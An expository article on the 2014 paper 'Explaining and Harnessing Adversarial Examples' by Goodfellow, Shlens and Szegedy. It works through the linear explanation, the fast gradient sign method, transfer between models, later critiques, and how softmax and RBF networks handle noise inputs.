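# Transferability, Rubbish-Class Inputs and RBF Networks in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples"

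## Adversarial examples and the linear argument

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it while a person still sees the right class. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all then at Google, posted *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* in December 2014 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2015. Their main claim is that neural networks make these errors because they behave too much like linear models, which are among the simplest classifiers.

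The paper's best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda. A network labelled the original a panda with 60% confidence and an altered copy a gibbon with 99% confidence. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for general readers, that the alteration was too small to change the 8-bit version of the image printed in the paper.

### Logits, confidence and gradients

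A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Much of the early work on adversarial examples used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1. It then assigns the image to one of ten classes.

The simplest model for this job is softmax regression, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* describes as a single-layer neural network. For each class, the model has one weight per pixel. It multiplies each pixel value by its weight, then adds the products and a constant to get the class's score, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten results. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability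 is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%.

Softmax regression is called a linear model despite its exponentials because its logits are weighted sums of the pixels. A deep network has layers of units between the pixels and the logits. The main deep model in the 2014 paper is a maxout network, in which each unit computes several linear functions of its inputs and outputs the largest value.

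Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. This loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. For an MNIST image, this gradient has 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases.

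### What was known in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), including Goodfellow, introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a standard optimisation routine to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The search worked on every sample and every network they studied. For example, they got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, to label a series of pictures as ostriches. The paper was later runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award, and ICLR (2024) credited it with helping to start the study of attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

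More surprisingly, the altered images also fooled networks that had played no part in making them. This is now called transfer, where an adversarial example made on one model, the source model, also fools another, the target model. To measure it, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third network with the same layer sizes as the first network on the second half. Then they altered test images until the first network got all of them wrong, which took an average change of about 0.06 per pixel (a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1).

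At that size, the images transferred only modestly. The network with different layer sizes misclassified 26.2% of them and the network trained on different data misclassified 5.9%, compared with about 2% of unaltered test images for both. When the researchers scaled up the same changes to an average of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size produced error rates below 3% on all three networks. The direction of the change therefore carried over between models, even those with no training images in common, and a somewhat larger step in that direction made the effect clear.

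Nobody had a good explanation for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described them as lying in "pockets" of very low probability, and suggested that these might be spread through the space of images as the rational numbers are spread among the reals, so that they are near every point but almost never hit by chance. This description fits a highly nonlinear function, and Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the early explanations focused on nonlinearity and overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. Szegedy and colleagues themselves thought overfitting could not fully explain adversarial examples, because the examples transfer between models. They also calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input, but conceded that these limits did not explain transfer.

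In November 2014, a month before the linear argument appeared, the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the 2013 paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. In the slides, published in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Shalizi called the magnification limits "not very persuasive" as an explanation and observed that the networks were not overfitting in any obvious sense. Someone in the audience wondered whether adversarial examples might be a generic effect of very high dimensions. Shalizi also wanted to know what they would look like for other kinds of classifier.

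The 2013 paper already contained part of the answer. Three of its models were softmax regressions, which have no hidden layer and compute their logits linearly from the pixels. The least constrained of them was about as easy to fool as two networks with hidden layers. Reducing its accuracy to zero took an average change of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two networks.

### Many small changes, one large sum

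Goodfellow and colleagues started from the linear case. Take a classifier that chooses between two classes by a weighted sum of its inputs, written w·x, where x is the list of input values and w the list of weights. The sum is the lead of one class over the other. Now add a perturbation η, a list of small changes, one for each input value:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Adding a perturbation η to an input x changes the linear model's score by w·η. This change does not depend on x, so a perturbation that fools the model on one image changes the score by the same amount on any other.

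Suppose next that no input value may change by more than ε, the perturbation size. How large can w·η get? Each input contributes its own change times its own weight, so the attacker does best by raising the input by the full ε wherever the weight is positive and lowering it by ε wherever the weight is negative. In symbols, η = ε sign(w). Every input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and nothing cancels. With n inputs and a mean weight size of m, the total is

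w·η = εmn

The paper prints η = sign(w) at this step, omitting the ε needed to get the total. To lower the score instead of raising it, the attacker reverses every sign.

The shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the limit on the change to each input stays at ε. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so with ε = 0.25 and a mean weight size, m, of 0.05, the score moves by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. With the same ε and m, the score for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs would move by 38.4. This assumes that weights do not shrink as the number of inputs grows, which later critics disputed.

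Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. Suppose each pixel has an equal chance of going up or down by 0.25, and all the weights have the same magnitude, 0.05. Each pixel then contributes either +0.0125 or −0.0125, and most of these contributions cancel. The typical size of what remains is 0.0125 × √784, or 0.35. The adversarial perturbation changes each pixel by the same amount but moves the score 28 times as far.

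If the right class leads by 5, the model is 99.3% confident in it. Typical random-sign noise that happens to go against the right class cuts the lead to 4.65 and the confidence to 99.1%. The adversarial perturbation turns the lead into a deficit of 4.8, making the model 99.2% confident in the wrong class. With equal weights, a perturbation that has the correct sign on only 80% of the pixels still moves the score by 5.9, which is enough to flip the answer.

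The factor of 28 is the square root of 784, and it is no accident of the example. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that any linear classifier withstands random noise better than adversarial changes by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of inputs, with a constant that depends on how rarely the noise may succeed. They also checked it on MNIST, with a linear classifier that told fours from fives. They scaled every image to length 1. An adversarial change of average length 0.08 was enough to flip the label, whereas random noise had to reach 0.97 before it flipped more than 1% of the labels. That is a ratio of about 12. For 784 inputs and a tolerance of 1%, their theorem allows anything from about 9 to 19. The average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other digit was 0.72, so the adversarial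 change covered about a ninth of the way to a real example of the other class. (Fawzi and colleagues drew a different moral from Goodfellow's group: they blamed classifiers that are too inflexible for their task.)

The same arithmetic explains a result in the 2013 paper. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of digits, with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. A person could hardly read the digits. Accuracy was still 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large had reduced it to zero.

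### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, so it has no single list of weights w to take the signs of. But over a short enough distance any smooth function is nearly a straight line, and its slopes are the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore put the gradient of the loss in the place of w:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds ε · sign(∇ₓJ) to the input, where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input. This moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the model's loss. FGSM takes one step and needs one gradient calculation, which uses the same procedure as training. The 2013 method had to run an optimiser many times for each image.

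For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM is the best possible attack under the limit ε, for the reason just given. For a deep network, it assumes that the loss is approximately linear over the whole step, which may not hold. If the loss were as nonlinear as the earlier explanations supposed, its slope at the starting point would poorly predict its value after every pixel had changed by 0.25, and the attack should mostly fail.

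Goodfellow and colleagues had a reason to expect that it would not. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easy to train. A rectified linear unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. A maxout unit is made of straight pieces by definition. Even sigmoid units, whose response is an S-shaped curve, train best when their inputs stay near the middle of the S, where it is almost straight. In the paper's discussion, Goodfellow and colleagues write that models that are easy to optimise are easy to mislead. Goodfellow later showed the linearity directly. He added an adversarial perturbation to a photograph of a car, at strengths from −10 to +10 times its normal size, and plotted the logits. They formed straight lines far from the original photograph.

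On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM gave softmax regression an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3% in the wrong answers. The maxout network had a lower error rate, 89.4%, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A step of 0.25 in every pixel is about four times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed, and it leaves a visible grey texture over a digit that is still easy to read. Size alone does not explain the errors, because random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 produced much lower error rates in the 2013 tests, about 5% on two networks with hidden layers and between 11% and 23% on the softmax regressions.

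The softmax regression result shows that a model can fail almost completely on adversarial examples without any nonlinearity. The maxout result is weaker evidence. It shows that following the gradient in a straight line is enough to fool a deep network most of the time, as the linear argument predicts, but it does not show that linearity is why such networks are vulnerable.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method constructively, which is the "harnessing" of the title. They mixed FGSM examples into the training of a maxout network and lowered its error rate on unaltered digits.

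Goodfellow and colleagues then asked what else the linear argument could explain. If a perturbation works because it lines up with a model's weights, it should also work on other models with similar weights, but that leaves open why separately trained networks would have similar weights. A linear score also keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so they asked how a classifier handles a rubbish-class input, one that belongs to none of its classes, such as random noise. (That same month, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published images of this kind that networks classified with near-certainty, which they called fooling images.) Finally, if linearity causes adversarial examples, a less linear model should resist them better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near a stored centre point and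 more weakly with distance from it.

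## Why adversarial examples transfer: the 2014 explanation and later tests

Neither tiny pockets nor overfitting could easily explain why adversarial examples transfer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* adds a second puzzle: when several models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often give it the same wrong class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed one explanation for the transfer and another for the agreement between models.

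"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argues that adversarial examples transfer between models because they fill broad regions. A perturbation η only needs a positive dot product with the loss gradient, so that it raises the loss, and a large enough ε. The paper illustrates this by moving one image of a 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction. The maxout network's wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. When the regions are this broad, an example that fools one model has a fair chance of also falling in a region where another model errs.

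"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that the models agree on the wrong class because every network resembles the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from any part of the data, because learning algorithms generalise. This would explain why separately trained networks have similar weights.

How closely do the weights have to match? Take two linear models whose weights all have the same size, m, and suppose that the signs match on a fraction p of the n pixels. An attack made on the first model pushes the second model's score the intended way on the matching pixels and the opposite way on the rest:

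εm·pn − εm·(1 − p)n = εmn(2p − 1)

In the earlier MNIST example, εmn was 9.8. With p = 0.6, the second model's score moves by 1.96, and with p = 0.5, when the signs are unrelated, it does not move. A shift of 1.96 flips any digit on which the right class leads by less than that. A digit with a lead of 5 keeps its label, and flipping it at the same ε would take matching signs on just over 75% of the pixels. The factor 2p − 1 is also the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

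### The 2014 test

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on two shallow models, a softmax regression and an RBF network. They looked only at the examples that the maxout network misclassified.

| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Gave maxout's wrong class, on all maxout errors | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gave maxout's wrong class, where both models erred | 84.6% | 54.3% |
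| Error rate implied by these two figures | about 65% | about 29% |

A model that gives maxout's wrong class has itself made an error, so the first row is the model's error rate multiplied by the second row. The error rates are therefore 65% for softmax regression (54.6/84.6) and 29% for the RBF network (16.0/54.3). Much of the gap in the first row arises because the examples fooled softmax regression more than twice as often. The second row is the fairer comparison, and it still favours the linear account because, when they erred, the linear model gave maxout's wrong class much more often than the RBF network did.

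The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. Guessing among the nine wrong classes would produce about 11%, and the RBF network was supposed to be the nonlinear model. It also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, so Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that its behaviour has a strong linear component. But some digits look alike, so any kind of model is more likely to mistake a perturbed 4 for a 9 than for a 0, and the experiment did not control for this. It also used a single dataset and a single source model, and it did not compare the weights of models trained on different subsets, which is what the claim is about. Goodfellow and colleagues were suitably cautious, concluding that linear behaviour could account for a significant share of the common mistakes but not all of them.

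Another result in the paper bears on transfer. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random seeds and averaged their predictions to form an ensemble. Adversarial examples made on the whole ensemble fooled it 91.1% of the time, and examples made on just one member fooled it 87.9% of the time. One network in twelve cannot usually change the average prediction by itself, so most of the others must have made errors too. But the networks shared a design and a training set, so this is an easy case for transfer.

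The other result involves an ordinary maxout network and one trained on adversarial examples. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The adversarially trained network misclassified only 17.9% of the examples made on itself. Since FGSM is the best possible attack on a two-class linear model, the linear explanation does not fit this network exactly.

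### Objections and larger tests

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the basis of the linear argument. As the number of inputs grows, the shift w·η grows, but so does w·x, the score the attacker has to overturn. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

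Tanay and Griffin also built a classification problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image in the direction of the weights turned a black right half grey and then white, which really does change the class. They argued that when linear classifiers do have adversarial examples, these differ in kind from those of deep networks. On MNIST, the linear classifier's perturbations are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the perturbation in the panda example is invisible in the image and looks like noise when shown on its own.

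Tanay and Griffin proposed that real images lie near a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples exist where a class boundary runs close to that sheet. A boundary can tilt towards the sheet along directions in which the images hardly vary, with almost no loss of accuracy. In one calculation, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changed the class of only 0.2% of the points. Their account keeps the 2014 point that a flat boundary can be vulnerable, but not the claim that linearity and many inputs are enough to make it so. It explains transfer less well. They suspected that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks, but networks trained on different images should overfit in different ways, so their boundaries should tilt differently.

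Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used five well-known networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly. With an average change of about 0.09 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), examples made on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors 14% to 33% of the time. Much smaller perturbations still fooled the network they were made on, but fooled the others at most 16% of the time. This fits the 2014 requirement that ε be large enough.

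Images altered to produce a chosen wrong label rarely transferred when they were made using only one network. For each image, the researchers picked a target class far in meaning from the correct one and altered the image until the network classified it as the target. A second network then gave the target label only 0% to 4% of the time. Altering images to fool four networks at once, with a somewhat larger change, raised the rate on a fifth network to between 11% and 46%. When the researchers did not choose a target class, pairs of fooled networks still gave the same wrong label for 13% to 40% of the images, far above chance with 999 wrong labels available. The agreement on wrong labels that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for ten digits therefore also exists on ImageNet, in a weaker form.

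The 2014 explanation fared worse. Liu and colleagues compared the loss gradients of different networks on the same images and found them almost at right angles. In the worked example above, that corresponds to p close to 0.5, where almost nothing should transfer, and they concluded that the 2014 account of aligned weights fails on ImageNet. Some transfer could still occur, because these networks take about 150,000 input values. With that many inputs, even if the cosine between two networks' gradients were only 0.02, a perturbation made on one would move the other's score about eight times as far as typical random noise. But a cosine of 0.02 means that the signs match on only 51% of the inputs, far less agreement than we would expect if the networks all resembled one linear classifier.

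Liu and colleagues found a closer match in the decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes. In a plane through one photograph of a fish, the boundaries around the correctly classified region nearly coincided across the five networks. The regions beyond were sometimes more complex than the 2014 plot suggests. As the researchers moved another image along one network's gradient, a second network's answer went from right to wrong and back again more than once.

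Goodfellow returned to the question as a co-author of *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which measured how broad the adversarial regions are. The method counts perturbations that all fool the model and are all at right angles to one another. If a perturbation needs at least a fraction α of the best one's effect to work, then at most 1/α² perturbations of the same length can work while staying at right angles. A requirement of 15% therefore allows at most 44.

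The experiment roughly matched this prediction. For a fully connected network on MNIST, an average of 44 perpendicular directions, out of a possible 784, fooled the source model, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper target model. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. This is good evidence that adversarial examples fill broad regions. For two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the counts were only 15 and 2, so the breadth depends heavily on the kind of model.

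Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different models. For most pairs, this distance was smaller than the distance from an image to either boundary, even in directions unrelated to an attack. In one case, the source model's boundary lay 1.64 from a typical image in the adversarial direction, and the boundary of an adversarially trained target lay another 0.63 away, so an attack of length 5 crosses both.

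The data may partly explain why the boundaries are so close. Tramèr and colleagues took the average 3 and the average 7 and, without using any model, shifted every digit towards the other class along the line between the two averages. This cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98% to 39%, of a quadratic model from 99% to 51%, and of a fully connected network from 99% to 43%. They proved that such a shift must fool a classifier at least some of the time if the classifier's internal features roughly preserve the direction between the class averages and its final weights line up with that direction. A convolutional network, whose features did not meet the first condition, kept an accuracy of 76%. The theorem is close to the 2014 idea that the data impose a linear direction on every model, but it applies only to models that meet both conditions.

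On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. The researchers then prevented this transfer by altering two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel reveals the class by itself, so a linear model cannot use the pair, but a quadratic model can identify the class by multiplying the two values. After training on these images, each model still had adversarial examples, but neither model's examples fooled the other. Two accurate but vulnerable models therefore need not share adversarial examples if they rely on different features of the same images.

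### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed transfer entirely to the features that models learn. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does under the worst perturbation that the attacker is allowed to make. Useful features that are not robust are called non-robust. Training for accuracy rewards both kinds, including patterns that a person cannot make out. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will make both misclassify the image.

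Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a wrong class, and then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well above chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that helps to predict the class in ordinary images.

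This account keeps the 2014 idea that models make similar mistakes because they learn similar things, but it does not require the models to be linear. The two accounts are compatible. A weighted sum of hundreds of pixels, each with a small weight, can be a very useful feature, but it would not be robust because small changes to every pixel can add up to a large change in the sum, εmn.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a model can also have adversarial examples that do not transfer. The method perturbs an image to push one network towards a chosen wrong class while ten other networks still classify it correctly. On CIFAR-10, these examples fooled the source network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard ones. But a newly trained network gave the chosen wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard examples. Under a different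 limit on the perturbation, these transfer rates were 1.7% and 82.5%.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. Networks trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and those trained on non-transferring ones classified 2.5% correctly. In a reply published with the comment, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that non-transferring adversarial examples exist and argued that they strengthen the link between transfer and features, since removing one removed the other. That seems right, and it also means that what makes a network vulnerable need not be what makes its adversarial examples transfer, although the linear account explained both together.

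In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn from images without labels. They describe these features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. If so, classifiers share adversarial examples partly because people train them in the same way, as well as on similar data.

### Functions and representations

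*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) examines what two networks must have in common for attacks to transfer. It considers two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations, the lists of numbers a network calculates between its input and output. Any change to the input affects both networks' outputs identically, but a change made directly to the first network's representation has a different effect when applied to the second's. If the second representation is a random rotation of the first, the change is as likely to help the right answer as to hurt it, and with 512 internal dimensions its typical effect is about 4% of its effect on the first network.

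They checked this on ten CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and different random seeds. Input perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the source networks but mostly failed on new ones, with some transfer at the earliest layer. This supports the claim in the 2014 paper's summary that transfer occurs partly because different models learn similar functions, and it shows that the models' internal weights need not match. However, the proof assumes this similarity and does not explain why separately trained networks would respond alike to altered images that appear in neither training set.

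One candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. The features cannot all be at right angles, so activating one partly activates others, and an attacker can exploit this interference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that in small artificial models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In a full-sized image classifier, they could show only that robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to control superposition directly.

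Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) connected the idea to transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to identify which of seven classes had the most evidence in the input, with all information passing through two internal dimensions. When the evidence for each class varied independently, each training run arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred between runs 5% of the time. When the classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, the transfer rate was 33%. When correlations in the data fixed the order of all seven classes around a circle, the rate was 98%.

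These networks consisted of two linear layers, so they stayed equally linear while attacks went from almost never transferring to almost always transferring. Stevinson and colleagues present their work as refining the 2014 account. In their view, linearity lets an attacker follow the gradient, and the arrangement of features determines which directions work and whether another model shares them. Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed that the same data would always lead to nearly the same linear weights. That is reasonable for softmax regression, which has no narrow middle layer, but a network that has to compress its input can do so in many ways unless the data exclude most of them.

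The transfer rates come from the artificial task. For image classifiers, the evidence is that networks trained from different seeds developed similar patterns of interference between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, these patterns predicted how an attack would affect other classes well when the researchers limited the last layer to two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten, one for each class (0.16).

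## Rubbish inputs and RBF networks, 2014 to 2026

Work on transfer deals with images close to real ones. The linear argument also implies that a classifier built from nearly linear parts should assign high confidence to meaningless inputs far from any real image, while an RBF network should not.

### A class for everything else

In an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues describe how a classifier should treat a rubbish-class input, such as random noise. If a model gives each class a separate probability, all of them should be near zero for such an input. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so the best a softmax model can do is spread them evenly, at 10% for each of the ten digits.

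An older remedy was to teach the model about rubbish directly. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, applied it to digit recognition. LeCun et al. (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, built a rubbish class into the training of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. (The 2014 appendix credits the idea to a citation that prints as a question mark, but an online conversion of the paper shows the key "LeCun+98".)

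LeNet-5 ended in RBF units. Its lower layers turned an image into 84 numbers, and each output unit computed the squared distance, d, from those numbers to a stored pattern for its character. In one version of the training loss, each character's probability is proportional to e^(−d), and the rubbish class's probability is proportional to a constant, e^(−λ). If λ is 5, the nearest pattern is at d = 1 and the others are far away, that character gets 98% of the probability. If the nearest pattern is instead at d = 9, the rubbish class gets 98%.

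LeCun et al. chose RBF outputs partly to reject images that were not characters, most of which they expected to fall outside the regions where the units respond. Goodfellow et al. made much the same argument sixteen years later.

A garbage class has limits, because nobody can collect examples of everything that is not a digit. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, found that adding a garbage class and requiring a minimum confidence both help, but neither is generally enough when inputs show kinds of object that were absent from training.

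### Evolved fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) generated rubbish inputs with an evolutionary algorithm in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The algorithm mutated images at random and kept a mutant whenever the network gave it a higher confidence for some class than any earlier image had. One version changed pixels independently. Another changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

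On MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. Images made of independent pixels reached a median of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Many of these contained a fragment of their supposed class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

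Some of the images also fooled other networks. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a network with a different design, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Chance agreement would be about 0.1%. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seeds agreed on 64% of images, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6%.

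Nguyen and colleagues then tried the old remedy of putting the fooling images into an extra class and retraining the network, and they evolved new images against the result. On MNIST, the new images still received a median confidence of 99.15% after 15 rounds, by which point fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers attributed this to patterned images being easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also assigned the extra class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator. It had learned the generator's style, so there is little reason to expect the same protection against rubbish made in another way.

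### Noise is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that rubbish inputs that fool a network can be found without a search. If a two-class linear model with 784 weights of size 0.05 receives random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel, the size of its score is typically 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, which gives a confidence of 80%. Doubling the noise doubles the score and raises the confidence to 94%. Noise at ten times the original strength gives a score of 14 and a confidence above 99.999%, although it looks no more like a digit.

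For an RBF unit with its centre at μ, the paper gives the probability that the class is present as

p = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ))

where β is a matrix that sets how fast the response changes in each direction. The formula works only if β is negative definite, which makes the exponent negative everywhere except at the centre. With a positive β the "probability" would exceed 1 and grow with distance. The simplest suitable choice gives

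p = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance from the centre and σ sets the width of the response. Let σ be 5. A digit at a distance of 5 gets exp(−0.5), or 61%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about √784 = 28 and lies about 29 from a typical centre, so it gets exp(−16.8), about one in 20 million.

Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 noise samples to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 0.5.

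| Model | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoid outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | No errors |

The softmax regression result shows that shallow models have the problem too. Softmax caused part of the maxout network's errors because its probabilities must sum to 1 across the classes. Replacing it with separate sigmoids, each producing its own probability between 0 and 1, removed about a third of the errors. The RBF network's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because this noise is so far from every digit that any unit with a local response would give almost no output. Letters or half-erased digits would have been a harder test.

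Noise produces some classes more often than others. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. To get a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step that raised its probability. On CIFAR-10, a single try worked 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes. For airplanes, the hardest class, the rate was 24.7%, so an attacker would need about four tries. Trucks never appeared among the false positives from plain noise, but one step produced them every time. The comparison with evolution favors the one-step method, which counted 50% confidence as success and had only ten classes.

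Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also trained a maxout network to reject Gaussian noise. Its error rate on this noise fell to zero with no loss of accuracy on digits, but it was still vulnerable to noise modified by a single FGSM step.

None of the MNIST noise is a valid image. About half of its pixel values are below 0 and another 16% are above 1, so a system that accepts only valid images would reject it. The experiment supports the claim about linear scores far from the data, but it does not show how networks respond to noise with pixel values between 0 and 1.

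### What distance does to confidence

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved formal versions of both halves of the 2014 argument. A network of rectified linear units divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the differences between the logits grow linearly with the multiplier, so the confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights within a region.

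Hein and colleagues prove that an RBF network gives every class nearly the same probability when an input is far enough from all the training images. They cite the 2014 paper for the qualitative result, which it had not proved. Their network has a unit centered on each training image and passes weighted sums of the units' responses through softmax. With σ = 5, ten classes, and output weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, their formula puts every class within one percentage point of 10% once the distance to the nearest training image reaches 19. The Gaussian noise in the example above is well beyond that distance.

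The theorem about rectified linear units requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore tested valid noise images, made by blurring random or shuffled pixels and then adjusting the contrast. An ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 61% on these images, which is far less alarming than the 2014 result. But when the researchers searched for the change of up to 0.3 per pixel that most increased confidence, the average rose to 99.9%. Valid rubbish images that a network classifies confidently are therefore easy to make, though on MNIST random noise alone is not enough.

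To fix this, they trained the network to give every class equal probability on noise. Training on plain noise lowered the confidence on noise to 12%, but the same search raised it back to 81%, much as one gradient step had undone the noise training in 2014. Training on the worst noise within the 0.3 limit kept the average confidence at 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, even under attack. The error rate on digits rose from 0.53% to 0.69%.

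The benefit was uneven on other unfamiliar images. The MNIST network's average confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 82% to 75%, although some letters look like digits. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 76% to 74%. Multiplying an input by a large enough number still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem requires. Hein and colleagues concluded that the field still needed a neural network with the RBF guarantee.

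### Wrong, but not confident

Adversarial examples test an RBF network differently from rubbish inputs because they are close to real digits. On FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, the shallow RBF network in the 2014 paper had an error rate of 55.4%. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. The term does not describe the network's accuracy, since it misclassified more than half of the adversarial examples.

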